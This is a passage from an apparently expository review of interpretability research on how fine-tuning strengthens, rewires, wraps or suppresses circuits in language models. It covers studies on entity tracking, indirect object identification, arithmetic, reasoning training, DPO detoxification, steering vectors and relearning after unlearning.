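The most direct evidence of where the improvement lies came from copying activations between models. Copying the outputs of the tuned models' Value Fetcher heads into Llama-7B was enough to bring it up to their accuracy. Copying the Transmitters' outputs also helped substantially, but less. However, the copied heads came from the larger, tuned circuits. Goat-7B had 56 Value Fetchers, of which at most 27 were among Llama-7B's original ones. The copied outputs also include contributions from earlier components. The experiment therefore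 shows that the improvement appears at the fetching step, but not how much of it comes from the old heads. Copying only the shared heads would help to answer that.

Every model that Prakash and colleagues tested finds the object's position and fetches the word from there, so their title, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, is right about the procedure. But the title is misleading if "mechanism" means the original set of heads, since those explain less than half of the gain. The researchers report that the tuned models need additional components, and they caution that one task and three fine-tuned models cannot show whether the result is typical.

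### Amplification on a task the base model already does

The evidence that fine-tuning strengthens an old circuit is better in a smaller model. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* examined GPT-2 small on *indirect object identification*. Given "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", the model should continue with "Rebecca". In the known circuit for this task, some heads detect that "Mark" occurs twice. *S-Inhibition* heads then steer attention away from "Mark", and *Name Mover* heads copy "Rebecca" to the output. *Negative Name Mover* heads oppose them by lowering the logit of "Rebecca".

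The researchers fine-tuned the model on 6,360 such sentences and measured how far the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one. They also reported how much the newly added components contributed. Subtracting that contribution from the tuned circuit's score, on the assumption that the added components help, gives the score of the old circuit:

| Passes through the data | Full model | Old circuit alone | Share of the gain ($s$) |
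|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.55 | 3.09 | – |
| 1 | 6.32 | 5.02 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 9.30 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 13.78 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.24 | 0.99 |

The old circuit accounts for most of the gain from the start of training and nearly all of it by the end. For example, after training, one Name Mover head attends less to the wrong name and writes the right one more strongly. The Negative Name Movers also grew stronger, even though they make the right answer less likely, so training did not strengthen only the components that help.

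These shares overstate strengthening somewhat, because some of the old circuit's backup heads changed roles and became regular Name Movers, which is recruitment from within the circuit. The direct contribution of one such head rose from 0.4 to 1.8 logits. The shares are also hard to compare with those for box-tracking, which use accuracy. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 gets about 98% of these sentences right before fine-tuning, so most of the rise from 3.55 to 26.83 made the model more confident in answers it already gave.

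The same study repeated the experiment on a task about years. The model is given the year a war began, such as 1713, and must complete the year it ended with a later one in the same century. This circuit uses MLP layers as well as heads, and training amplified both. In the base model, one MLP layer favoured some later years over earlier ones by up to 40 units. After three passes through the data, the difference reached 140. Such large changes in MLP layers are a reason for caution about the box-tracking result, which is based on heads alone.

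Fine-tuning can also strengthen a circuit by changing parts of the model outside it. Gupta and colleagues compared two models before and after their final RL stage, which made them follow wrong hints more readily. They ran each version with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, directly below the heads that attend to the hinted answer. For hints of the form "I think the answer is B", the swap moved each version's hint-following 61–73% of the way to the other's. The RL stage therefore increased the influence of hints largely by changing attention in earlier layers, which fits their finding that the weights of the hint-following heads matter little.

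### Damage and recovery

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* also reports training GPT-2 small on deliberately wrong sentences. In one dataset, the final name was the subject, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes through this data, the logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06, so the model strongly favored the wrong name. The components were mostly the old ones, but their function had reversed rather than strengthened. The Name Movers had begun to copy the subject, and the Negative Name Movers had begun to suppress it. Removing the S-Inhibition heads no longer made a significant difference.

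In another dataset, a random name replaced the right one. After three passes, the model still ranked the right name, "Mary", first in an example sentence with a logit of 21.70, but "Elizabeth" was close behind at 21.40. The S-Inhibition heads had begun steering attention away from both names in the sentence. Counting only right answers would have missed most of this damage.

The researchers then retrained the damaged models on correct sentences for three to five passes. The old roles came back stronger than in the original model, and the circuits found afterwards had a faithfulness of 95–96%. On the task about years, training on corrupted data had driven the difference in probability between later and earlier years to −97%, and three passes of clean data brought it to 94%. This quick recovery is weak evidence that the old circuit had survived in some form, because three passes also change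 an undamaged model a great deal. The study would have needed to compare these results with retraining a model that never had the circuit.

Further training can make a task less dependent on its circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about one billion weights, through pretraining, including a final stage on about 51 billion tokens of selected text. For indirect object identification, the measured necessity of the circuit fell from 50–70% through most of the main stage to 9–13% after the final stage. On a multiple-choice task about colours, removing a small circuit did no more damage than removing a random set of components of the same size. The amplification seen in GPT-2 small on the task it was trained on may therefore be a special case.

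### Tasks on which the base model starts poorly

Wang and colleagues argue that earlier studies found fine-tuning strengthened existing circuits because they chose tasks the base model could already do. They fine-tuned the open model Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of maths problem. LoRA training at rank 32 raised its accuracy on addition and subtraction from 46.9% to 97.4% with numbers up to 100, and from 9.9% to 69.7% with numbers up to 500.

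The researchers searched for a circuit at the start and at ten checkpoints during training, keeping the top 5% of edges each time. They measured turnover as

$$\frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n\,N}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of edges (or components) that enter or leave the circuit in the $i$-th of $n$ intervals between checkpoints, and $N$ is the number at the start. If a circuit starts with 1,000 edges and 200 change in each interval, the rate is 20%. This is the measure behind the earlier finding that edges changed two to three times as much as components. Turnover slowed as accuracy rose, and most of it occurred in the middle layers, with little in the earliest ones. Edges also changed more than components under full fine-tuning, under two other methods that train few weights, and in two larger models of 2.7 and 6.7 billion weights.

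This evidence suggests that fine-tuning builds a new circuit, but it has two weaknesses besides the bias toward edges discussed earlier. First, an edge just inside the top 5% can drop out after a tiny change in its score, so some of the turnover reflects the cut-off. Second, the base model gets nine in ten of the hardest sums wrong, and its circuit, being faithful, largely reproduces those wrong answers. Replacing the circuit's edges therefore does not mean that training discarded a working method of addition.

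They did find a practical use for the result. They gave LoRA a higher rank, 32 instead of 8, in the five layers whose edges had changed most, and compared this with extra rank in five random layers and with uniform rank 16. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Before training | Uniform rank | Extra rank in random layers | Extra rank in most-changed layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
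| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Number sequences | 15.7 | 83.4 | 81.7 | 92.2 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
| Linear functions | 32.0 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 |

The targeted version outperformed uniform LoRA on every task while training fewer weights (0.72% of the model's total compared with 0.88%). The gain was large for sequences and small for most of the other tasks. Part of it may come from the learning rate, which was usually higher in the selected layers than in ordinary LoRA. Choosing the layers also requires a circuit from an already fine-tuned model, so a developer would have to fine-tune the model twice. The result is also consistent with strengthening, because extra capacity should help wherever the important changes happen, whether they build a new circuit or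 improve an old one.

Another experiment fits the idea that fine-tuning assembles new circuits from existing parts. Before fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B solved only 0.9% of two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. Wang and colleagues merged the circuits for addition and subtraction with those for multiplication and division, and found that 69 of the merged circuit's top 100 edges were also in the top 100 for the two-step task. Using the merged circuit to choose the LoRA layers gave 65.5% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the two-step task's own circuit and 62.3% for random layers. But the circuits for the two kinds of simple arithmetic already shared 51 of their top 100 edges, so some of the overlap may just reflect what all arithmetic prompts have in common.

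### Training on long reasoning

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) used the same gradient method as Wang and colleagues to search for circuits in models trained to write out long solutions to maths problems. In a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, about two-thirds of the base circuit's attention heads and all of its MLP layers remained active, and many new heads joined the circuit.

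The training method made a large difference to how the circuit changed. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one maths dataset, once with SFT and once with RL. SFT steadily added heads, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most stayed until the end. RL activated fewer heads, and these came and went as the model's reward rose and fell. Both runs used the same base model and data source, so the base model's initial skill cannot explain why SFT changed the circuit more.

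The role of the new heads is less clear. To find them, Park and colleagues contrasted typical openings of a reasoning model's answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with openings typical of the base model. Heads that only set the style of an answer would therefore also appear as new. Removing selected new heads lowered a 1.5-billion-weight model's score on a 2024 maths competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, or one question out of 30. In the seven-billion-weight version, removing such heads raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Switching off about ten heads that SFT had added to Qwen2.5-Math often brought scores close to zero. But switching off heads from a trivia circuit had the same effect in the smaller reasoning model, so a collapse does not show that the removed heads were specialised for reasoning.

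### Changing how the model generates text

A more drastic kind of further training changes how a model generates text. Ordinary language models are *autoregressive*, meaning they produce text from left to right. A *masked diffusion* model starts with blanks and fills them in over one or more passes, using the text on both sides. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two autoregressive models of about seven billion weights, Qwen2.5 and Llama-2, with diffusion models that other researchers had made from them.

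They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring edges in each model and measured the Jaccard overlap. They also averaged the layers where the important computation takes place, weighting them by the edges' scores. The tasks included the two from the GPT-2 study, filling in a missing phrase, and Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target (for example, 6 × (8 − 4) = 24).

| Task | Base model | Accuracy of base model | Edge overlap | Average layer, before and after |
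|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen2.5 | 96% | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| Indirect object | Llama-2 | 97% | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen2.5 | 96% | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 |
| Later year | Llama-2 | 94% | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Missing phrase | Qwen2.5 | 63% | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 |
| Missing phrase | Llama-2 | 64% | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5 | 24% | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 |
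| Countdown | Llama-2 | 25% | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |

For Countdown in the Qwen2.5 pair, an overlap of 0.008 means that only about 16 of the 1,000 edges are the same. Kong and colleagues conclude that the conversion preserves old computation when the earlier text is enough to give the answer and reorganises it when the model must use the whole sequence. The shift to earlier layers supports this conclusion in both pairs of models, but the overlap scores do not. Overlap is lower for the year task in Llama-2 (0.054), where they conclude that computation is preserved, than for the missing-phrase task in Qwen2.5 (0.225), where they conclude that it is reorganised.

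Fine-tuning can also reuse important parts of a circuit even when the overlap is low. On the indirect-object task in the Qwen2.5 pair, removing the shared edges cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of unshared edges left it at 92.4%. The measured overlap also depends on the contrast between the original and corrupted prompts. When the researchers corrupted the prompts by swapping the two names in the sentence, the overlap roughly doubled, from 0.193 to 0.390, with no change to either model. A study that infers a new circuit from changed edges could therefore be wrong.

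The conversion changed the training objective, the data and the way of generating text at once, so the study does not show which of them caused the reorganisation. The result is best read as the upper end of how much further training can rearrange a model, since ordinary fine-tuning keeps the left-to-right format.

### Whether the starting accuracy explains the difference

Fine-tuning may strengthen a circuit where the base model already partly succeeds and rewire the model where it fails, which would reconcile these results. GPT-2 small began with about 98% accuracy on indirect objects and fine-tuning amplified its circuit, while Pythia-1.4B began with 10–47% on addition and subtraction and many of its edges changed. The search method cannot fully explain the difference, because for the task about years the GPT-2 study used the same gradient method as Wang and colleagues and still found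 a circuit much like the original.

But several results do not fit. Llama-7B scored 66% on the box task before fine-tuning and kept its procedure. Qwen2.5 and Llama-2 started similarly, with 63–64% on missing phrases, but their computation moved about ten layers earlier. Kong and colleagues compared circuits only on questions that both models in a pair answered correctly, so the base model's failures cannot have directly produced the difference. Park and colleagues found that SFT and RL changed the same base model to different degrees.

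Starting accuracy may be one of several reasons the studies reached different conclusions, but this is only a plausible guess because the studies differ in many other ways. Prakash and colleagues trained on arithmetic and tested on boxes, while Wang and colleagues trained and tested on the same task. Wang and colleagues also inferred a new circuit mainly from changed edges, without testing what the components do.

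Testing this would require varying the starting accuracy while holding everything else fixed. Pythia makes this possible because its developers released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. A researcher could take several checkpoints whose accuracy on sums up to 100 ranges from almost zero to about half, and fine-tune each one in the same way on the same sums. Smaller sums would extend the range to tasks the model does well. For each checkpoint, the researcher would find the circuit, including MLP layers, before fine-tuning and measure $s$ in logits afterwards. Masks that move a number from one sum to another would test whether the components still do the same job. Edge turnover would count as rewiring only where it exceeded the difference between two circuit searches in the same model.

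If the reconciliation is right, $s$ should rise towards 1 as the starting accuracy rises, and the old components should keep their original functions more often. If $s$ is about the same at every checkpoint, Prakash and colleagues and Wang and colleagues must disagree for another reason, such as differences in their search methods or training data.

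## A small change on top of an old capability

A fine-tuned model can fail at a task its base model did well and still contain the mechanisms for doing it. Jain and colleagues, who proposed the idea of a wrapper to describe this case, tested how easily the old ability could be restored.

### Capability, relevance and wrapper

Jain and colleagues split each input into an instruction $x_i$ and the data $x_d$ it applies to. In "count a: b a c a b b", the instruction is to count the letter a and the data are the six letters. A *capability* $C$ is a function $f_C$ from data to answers, here the number of a's. A model possesses it if, for every input with that instruction, a linear probe on some layer $l$ gives the right answer:

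$$\text{Read}_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d)$$

This definition doesn't require the answer to reach the output, so a model can have a capability that it never uses. That makes it easier to show that a capability survived fine-tuning than it would be under a stricter definition.

Fine-tuning may then produce $g \circ f_C$, where the model computes $f_C$ and applies a further step $g$ to the result. The old capability is *strongly relevant* if $g \circ f_C$ gives the right answer on every possible input for the new task, and *weakly relevant* if it does so only on the fine-tuning examples. Jain and colleagues call $g$ a *wrapper* when the capability is weakly relevant and they can trace $g$ to particular components, usually in the second half of the model.

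Suppose the base model counts a's, and we fine-tune it to output the number of b's, using training strings that all contain $q = 1$ more b than a. The string "b a c a b b" has two a's and three b's, so the model can reach the answer 3 by learning to count b's or by applying a wrapper, $g(n) = n + 1$, to its old count of a's. Both rules fit all the training data. But "a b a c a b" has three a's and two b's, so a model that uses the wrapper answers 4 instead of 2.

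Another of their tasks is an example of strong relevance. The base model sorts a string of letters in its first block and picks out the fifth-largest letter in its last block. To return a different rank, only the last step has to change, whatever the string. Fine-tuning with a very small learning rate (the size of each training step) changed only that step and reached 91% accuracy. A rate ten times larger also distorted the sorting, and accuracy was 28.5%.

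### Counting letters

For their most controlled test, Jain and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into transformer weights. They therefore knew exactly how the base model counted a's. They fine-tuned it to count b's, varying how many training strings had the fixed difference between the two counts. The table gives the accuracy on new strings without that difference:

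| Learning rate | All training strings had the difference | 90% had it | None had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.2% | 0.7% | 27.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 39.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 100% | 100% |

On strings with the difference, every model in the first two columns got at least 94% right. A model therefore learned the shortcut whenever the data never contradicted it. When one example in ten contradicted the shortcut, the model learned the real count at the highest learning rate but not at the lowest.

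The attention patterns are consistent with a wrapper. After training at the two lower rates on strings that all had the difference, the model still attended to the a's. Deleting a single weight raised its accuracy at counting a's by more than 60%, and its answers still varied from string to string, so it was not giving the same number every time. Retraining restored the ability to count a's in a model tuned at a rate of 0.01 but not in one tuned at 0.1. The wrapper finding therefore applies to fine-tuning at low rates, which is the usual kind.

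Compiled weights are unusually tidy, so the researchers repeated the experiment on a transformer of about three million weights that had learned to count from strings generated by a formal grammar. When only 0.1% of the counting examples in pretraining involved counting b's, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings with exactly one more b than a's. When the share was 10% or 30%, the model learned to count the b's as long as some training strings did not fit that pattern.

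To look for the wrapper, they ranked weights by

$$\theta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

where $L$ is the loss on the old task of counting a's. This estimates how much the loss would fall if they set the weight $\theta_i$ to zero. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons brought back the old count and damaged the new one. The method picks neurons for their effect on the old task, so the result shows that there is a short way back, but not that these neurons compute "plus one".

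Linear probes could also still read the number of a's, usually about as well as in the base model. This is not very surprising, because a model that answers "number of a's plus one" has to compute the number of a's. In a stricter and more informative experiment, Jain and colleagues trained models to give the number of b's when the prompt asked for a's, and probes could still read the number of a's.

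They also introduced *reverse fine-tuning*, in which they train the tuned model on the old task again and count the steps until it recovers. Their control, a model that had learned to count b's but never a's, needed about 4,500 steps to learn to count a's perfectly, and did so only at the larger of two learning rates. Models that had seen many b's in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, but those that had seen hardly any took about 3,000. The researchers found wrappers in the second group, so the advantage over the control is smallest in the models that matter most to their theory.

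### Relearning to write a twist

Jain and colleagues then turned to something closer to ordinary language. They pretrained models with 91 million weights on simple children's stories, each with an instruction listing features such as a twist or a bad ending. They fine-tuned the models not to write twists, in some cases by adding the word "twist" to the instructions for stories without one. Finally, they trained them on stories that all had twists. The control had never seen a twist in pretraining. The table shows the percentage of generated stories with a twist, as Jain and colleagues measured it with a classifier that is 92% accurate:

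| Fine-tuning against twists | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out stories with twists | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Also added misleading instructions | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| The same, at a lower learning rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| None (control) | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Leaving out the twists hardly removed the ability, so only the models trained with misleading instructions can be fairly compared with the control. They recovered faster than the control, but the figures are noisy. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories, and the gap between 44% and 31% would then be a difference of two stories. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. In the tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

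### Toxic text after preference training

Developers care about wrappers mainly because much fine-tuning is meant to suppress something. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million weights, produce less toxic text. They wrote the output of an MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

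$$\sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Here $k_i$ is the pattern that neuron $i$ detects, $v_i$ is the vector it writes to the residual stream, and $\sigma$ is the layer's nonlinear function. A probe trained on about half a million online comments gave a direction that separates toxic from harmless text. For some neurons, $v_i$ points in nearly that direction, and these neurons make the model more likely to produce swear words and insults.

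The researchers then trained the model on pairs of continuations, one toxic and one not. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The training barely changed any weights, and the toxic neurons still wrote the same vectors. But they fired less, because tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers added up to a shift in their input $x$ that made $k_i \cdot x$ smaller. When Lee and colleagues multiplied $k_i$ by ten in seven of these neurons, the score rose to 0.458 and the text stayed as fluent as before. The close match with the original 0.453 may be partly luck, since such a large multiplier could make those neurons fire harder than they ever did in GPT-2.

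The shift is a small change that leaves an old capability in place, but it comes before the toxic neurons, as $f_C(h(x))$, whereas the wrapper in the counting model adds one after the count, as $g(f_C(x))$. The shift is also spread over many layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO spreads its changes because it penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty and can make large changes in a few places. Nobody has tested this by adding or removing the penalty in the same experiment, and the two studies also differ in model and task.

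Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, replied that quieter toxic neurons explain only a small part of the effect. Lee is also a co-author of this reply. The researchers took four base models and set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If Lee and colleagues' account were complete, this should have lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did. The scores come from a different classifier, so the GPT-2 figures do not match the earlier ones:

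| Model | Base model | 256 toxic neurons changed | Four groups of neurons changed | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and as little as 2.5% in Gemma. The rest comes from small shifts across the whole network. Some neurons write less in the toxic direction, and others write more in the opposite one. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose shifts reduced toxicity into four groups, and changing all four groups came close to DPO's effect or exceeded it. But these groups contain 52–58% of all MLP neurons. They also leave out the neurons whose shifts increased toxicity, which probably explains why the result sometimes exceeds DPO's effect.

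Both studies found that the toxic components survive almost unchanged, but they differ on how the model avoids toxic text. The later study has better evidence for its explanation, because it covers four models and directly tests the earlier claim. Yang and colleagues also lowered toxicity without any training, by changing the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%. This worked at least as well as DPO in all four models, although DPO itself had not made that change.

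### One trained vector per layer

The same problem arises with fine-tuning for reasoning. A *steering vector* is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), reinforcement learning rewards correct answers to maths problems and updates either all the weights, only LoRA adapters or only steering vectors. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used the same method to find out what the vectors do. They added one vector after each layer and froze everything else. The figures are average percentages on six maths tests:

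| Version | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, choosing tokens at random by probability | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Base model, always choosing the likeliest token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| Trained vectors at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All weights trained | 43.8 | 26.4 |

With the first row as the baseline, the vectors recover about 97% of the gain in Qwen and 96% in Llama. However, always choosing the most likely token, with no training, produces a third of Qwen's gain and two-thirds of Llama's. Reinforcement learning may work here partly by making the model's choices less random.

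It is tempting to conclude that full fine-tuning amounts to adding a few vectors. But if $F$ is the test score and $s$ the set of vectors, the experiment shows only that

$$F(\text{base} + s) \approx F(\text{tuned})$$

and very different models can have the same score. Sinii and colleagues' own results illustrate this. They also trained vectors at single layers of Qwen, and a vector at layer 4 scored 36.7 while one at layer 26, the last but one, scored 36.9. The shift from an early vector is nearly at right angles to the vector trained at a later layer, so the early vector does not just deliver the later one in advance. A vector at the very last layer scored 29.4, mostly by making answers begin with the word "To". Typing "To" at the end of the prompt gave about three-quarters of the same improvement.

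Full fine-tuning could use one or more of these routes, or one that no vector can reproduce. Researchers could test this by removing the vectors' directions from the fully tuned model's activations. If the gain disappeared, that would show that the model depends on those directions, which the matching scores cannot show.

The vectors offer some evidence that fine-tuning preserves old components. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the improvement it got from its own vectors, so whatever they act on had survived instruction tuning. But vectors from the seven-billion-weight maths model made the instruction-tuned model of the same size worse.

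### From "quickly revived" to "never removed"

Much of the case for wrappers depends on how fast an old ability returns. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. After fine-tuning, the model fails at the old task.
2. A short period of retraining restores the old ability.
3. A model that had really lost the ability would take about as long to relearn it as a model that never had it.
4. Therefore, fine-tuning did not remove the ability.

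The second premise can fail if researchers test only the old task. *Unlearning* methods try to delete chosen data or skills from a model. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a model treated with one such method recovered within four or five passes through the retraining data, but its accuracy on what it was supposed to have kept was 0%, so retraining had not revived an intact ability. Two other methods gave a more convincing result, because the models recovered sooner than models that had never seen the deleted data and kept their other skills.

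Testing the third premise requires a control that never had the ability but otherwise matches the tuned model. Without one, the tuned model may relearn faster because it has seen more data of the same kind, or because its weights are easier to train. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) has an unusually good control. It compares associations that a model had learned and lost with others it had never been told, matching the names, possible answers and amount of training. The lost associations came back faster in all three runs. Training on a wrong answer first gave no advantage, so practice with the question alone does not explain the effect.

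Even with a good control, faster relearning shows only that something useful survived, which may be less than the whole ability. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports that speech models relearn a forgotten language faster than models that never heard it. When the researchers swapped layers between the two kinds of model, the advantage shrank most when they swapped the layers that process sound before the model recognises speech sounds. Those layers help the model relearn the language but are not enough on their own to understand it. In letter counting, a tuned model might similarly keep the steps that locate the letters but lose the step that adds them up.

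Slow relearning doesn't prove that fine-tuning removed a capability, either. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network learned a grammar with several levels of rules, and fine-tuning then suppressed some of those rules. The network relearned the higher-level rules faster than a randomly initialized network learned them, but longer fine-tuning shrank this advantage. The lowest-level rules took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because retraining first had to undo the suppression.

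A stronger test is to retrain the model on data that could not teach the missing answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes unlearned models that recovered forgotten answers after training on questions with the same sentence structure but about different people or things. The new data did not contain the answers, so the models must still have stored them. Jain and colleagues retrained on the old task itself, so the objections above still apply to their step counts. Their pruning results are stronger evidence, because deleting one weight is very unlikely to teach a model to count.

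*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) took models that had unlearned Korean or arithmetic and trained new networks, starting from random weights, to imitate their outputs. The new networks behaved like the unlearned models but were much slower to learn the missing skill. The unlearned models therefore relearn quickly because of something in their weights that does not show in their ordinary behaviour.

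### Telling a wrapper from strengthening and competition

Pruning and retraining cannot always tell a wrapper from competition, since the old answer may return quickly in both cases. A better test is to damage the old circuit and see what happens to the new answer:

| Description | Answer to the old task after fine-tuning | Effect of damaging the old circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | The same, with more confidence | The improvement disappears |
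| Wrapper | Different | The new answer fails too |
| Competition | Different | The new answer survives |

If the old circuit is damaged, a wrapper fails too because it works on that circuit's result, whereas a competing circuit should only work better. An even simpler test for the counting model is to add one more a to the string. The answer will rise by one if the model counts a's and adds one, but will stay the same if it has learned to count b's.

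By this test, the toxicity result is not an example of a wrapper in the strict sense. The model does not compute an insult and then turn it into something polite, and damaging the toxic neurons should not affect its polite answers. The result looks more like competition, but neither Lee and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues identified a competing circuit that produces the polite text.

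## When one circuit grows at the expense of another

Fine-tuning can make an old answer less likely without weakening the circuit behind it, so competition is a stronger claim than a change in probabilities. If circuit A favours the answer in the fine-tuning data and circuit B favours the model's old answer, the claim that A grew at B's expense has four parts:

1. Both circuits exist in the base model.
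2. A's causal contribution to the output rises during fine-tuning.
3. B's causal contribution falls.
4. B's contribution falls because A's rises, and not because something else causes both changes.

### What would establish each part

To show that circuits A and B both exist before fine-tuning, a researcher has to find each one in the base model and check that removing it changes the logits. If A is missing from the base model, fine-tuning has built a new circuit rather than strengthened an existing one. To measure how much A grew and B shrank, the researcher removes each circuit separately from the base and tuned models, using the same prompts, and compares the changes in logits.

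Testing whether circuit A's growth caused circuit B's decline requires intervening in the training. One option is to freeze A's weights, repeat the fine-tuning, and see whether B still declines. If B declines as much as before, A's growth was not the cause. Freezing any set of weights may disturb training, so the experiment also needs a control run that freezes a random set of the same size.

Another option is to transplant A's later weights into an earlier model. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did this with three Pythia models during pretraining. The task was indirect object identification, where the right name is the one mentioned only once. Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name, and at its worst point the smallest model ranked the right name higher in only 32% of prompts. Some heads already copied the repeated name, but the head that later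 lowers that name's logit still did almost nothing. Giving that head its mature weights produced 35–68% of the total improvement in the logit difference between the two names, depending on the model. The head's growth therefore causes much of the recovery. But the logit difference combines everything that affects the two names, so this result does not show that the copying heads contribute less.

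### A toy model of two circuits that disagree

The following model is an invented illustration. Suppose only two answers are possible, A adds $a$ to the logit of the new one, and B adds $b$ to the logit of the old one. The probability of the new answer is

$$p = \sigma(a - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Fine-tuning on the new answer lowers the loss $L = -\log p$, whose gradients are

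$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = 1-p$$

Each training step therefore raises $a$ and lowers $b$ by the same amount. If $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, then $p = 0.12$. One step of size 1 changes them to $a = 1.88$ and $b = 2.12$, and $p$ rises to 0.44.

The error, $1-p$, made A grow and B shrink; A's growth did not cause B's decline. If we freeze $a$ at 1, $b$ still falls to 2.12 after one step. After two steps it is 1.37, compared with 1.56 when A is free to grow. A's growth slows B's decline here, because it reduces the error that pushes B down. Finding one circuit stronger and the other weaker after fine-tuning is therefore not enough to show that they competed.

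A *suppresses* B when A's growth causes B's decline. This can happen if the two circuits share something limited, such as a head's attention, whose weights sum to one. Suppose a head gives weight $w$ to the token that A needs and $1-w$ to the token that B needs, with $a = 4w$ and $b = 4(1-w)$. Training can then raise $a$ only by lowering $b$. A could also suppress B by writing a signal that makes B's heads attend elsewhere, much as the S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 steer attention away from the repeated name.

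### When the circuits agree

Two circuits can also interfere with each other's learning when both favour the right answer, because a strong circuit leaves little error for the other to learn from. The toy model then becomes $p = \sigma(a + b)$, and the gradient pushes both $a$ and $b$ up by $1-p$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, this push is only 0.018, so A hardly learns. Without B, it would be 0.27, about 15 times larger.

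*Starving* a circuit of the learning signal in this way leaves it about as strong as it was in the base model, whereas suppressing it makes it weaker. Researchers can test for starving by switching B off during fine-tuning and checking whether A grows faster.

### When the old task suffers

B can decline on the new prompts without harming the old task. Suppose the old answer is right on the old prompts and A is inactive there. The model is then right with probability $\sigma(b)$, which is 95% when $b = 3$. This falls to 89% if fine-tuning lowers $b$ to 2.12 everywhere, but stays at 95% if fine-tuning lowers $b$ only on prompts that resemble the new data.

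If A stays inactive on the old prompts, performance on the old task drops only if B is weaker on those prompts too. But if A also contributes on the old prompts, its growth can lower performance even when B is unchanged. With $b = 3$, for example, raising $a$ from 1 to 1.88 cuts the probability of the right answer from 88% to 75%.

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) studies small models that had learned two copying tasks and were then trained to refuse one. The models tended to refuse the other task too when both relied on the same circuitry. In models pretrained on a balanced mix, repairing one part of the second attention layer was enough to recover either task. After unbalanced pretraining, the tasks relied more on different parts. Whether fine-tuning harms an old task may therefore depend on how pretraining arranged the circuits.

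### In-context learning that appears and then fades

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed evidence of one strategy displacing another. They trained transformers from scratch, so their results do not directly concern fine-tuning. Their main model had two layers with eight attention heads each and no MLP layers.

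Each training sequence shows two images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, then a third image for the network to label. The third image belongs to the same class as one of the first two. There are 12,800 classes, and each keeps its label throughout training. The network can use in-context learning, which here means finding the matching image in the sequence and copying its label, or it can memorise each class's label.

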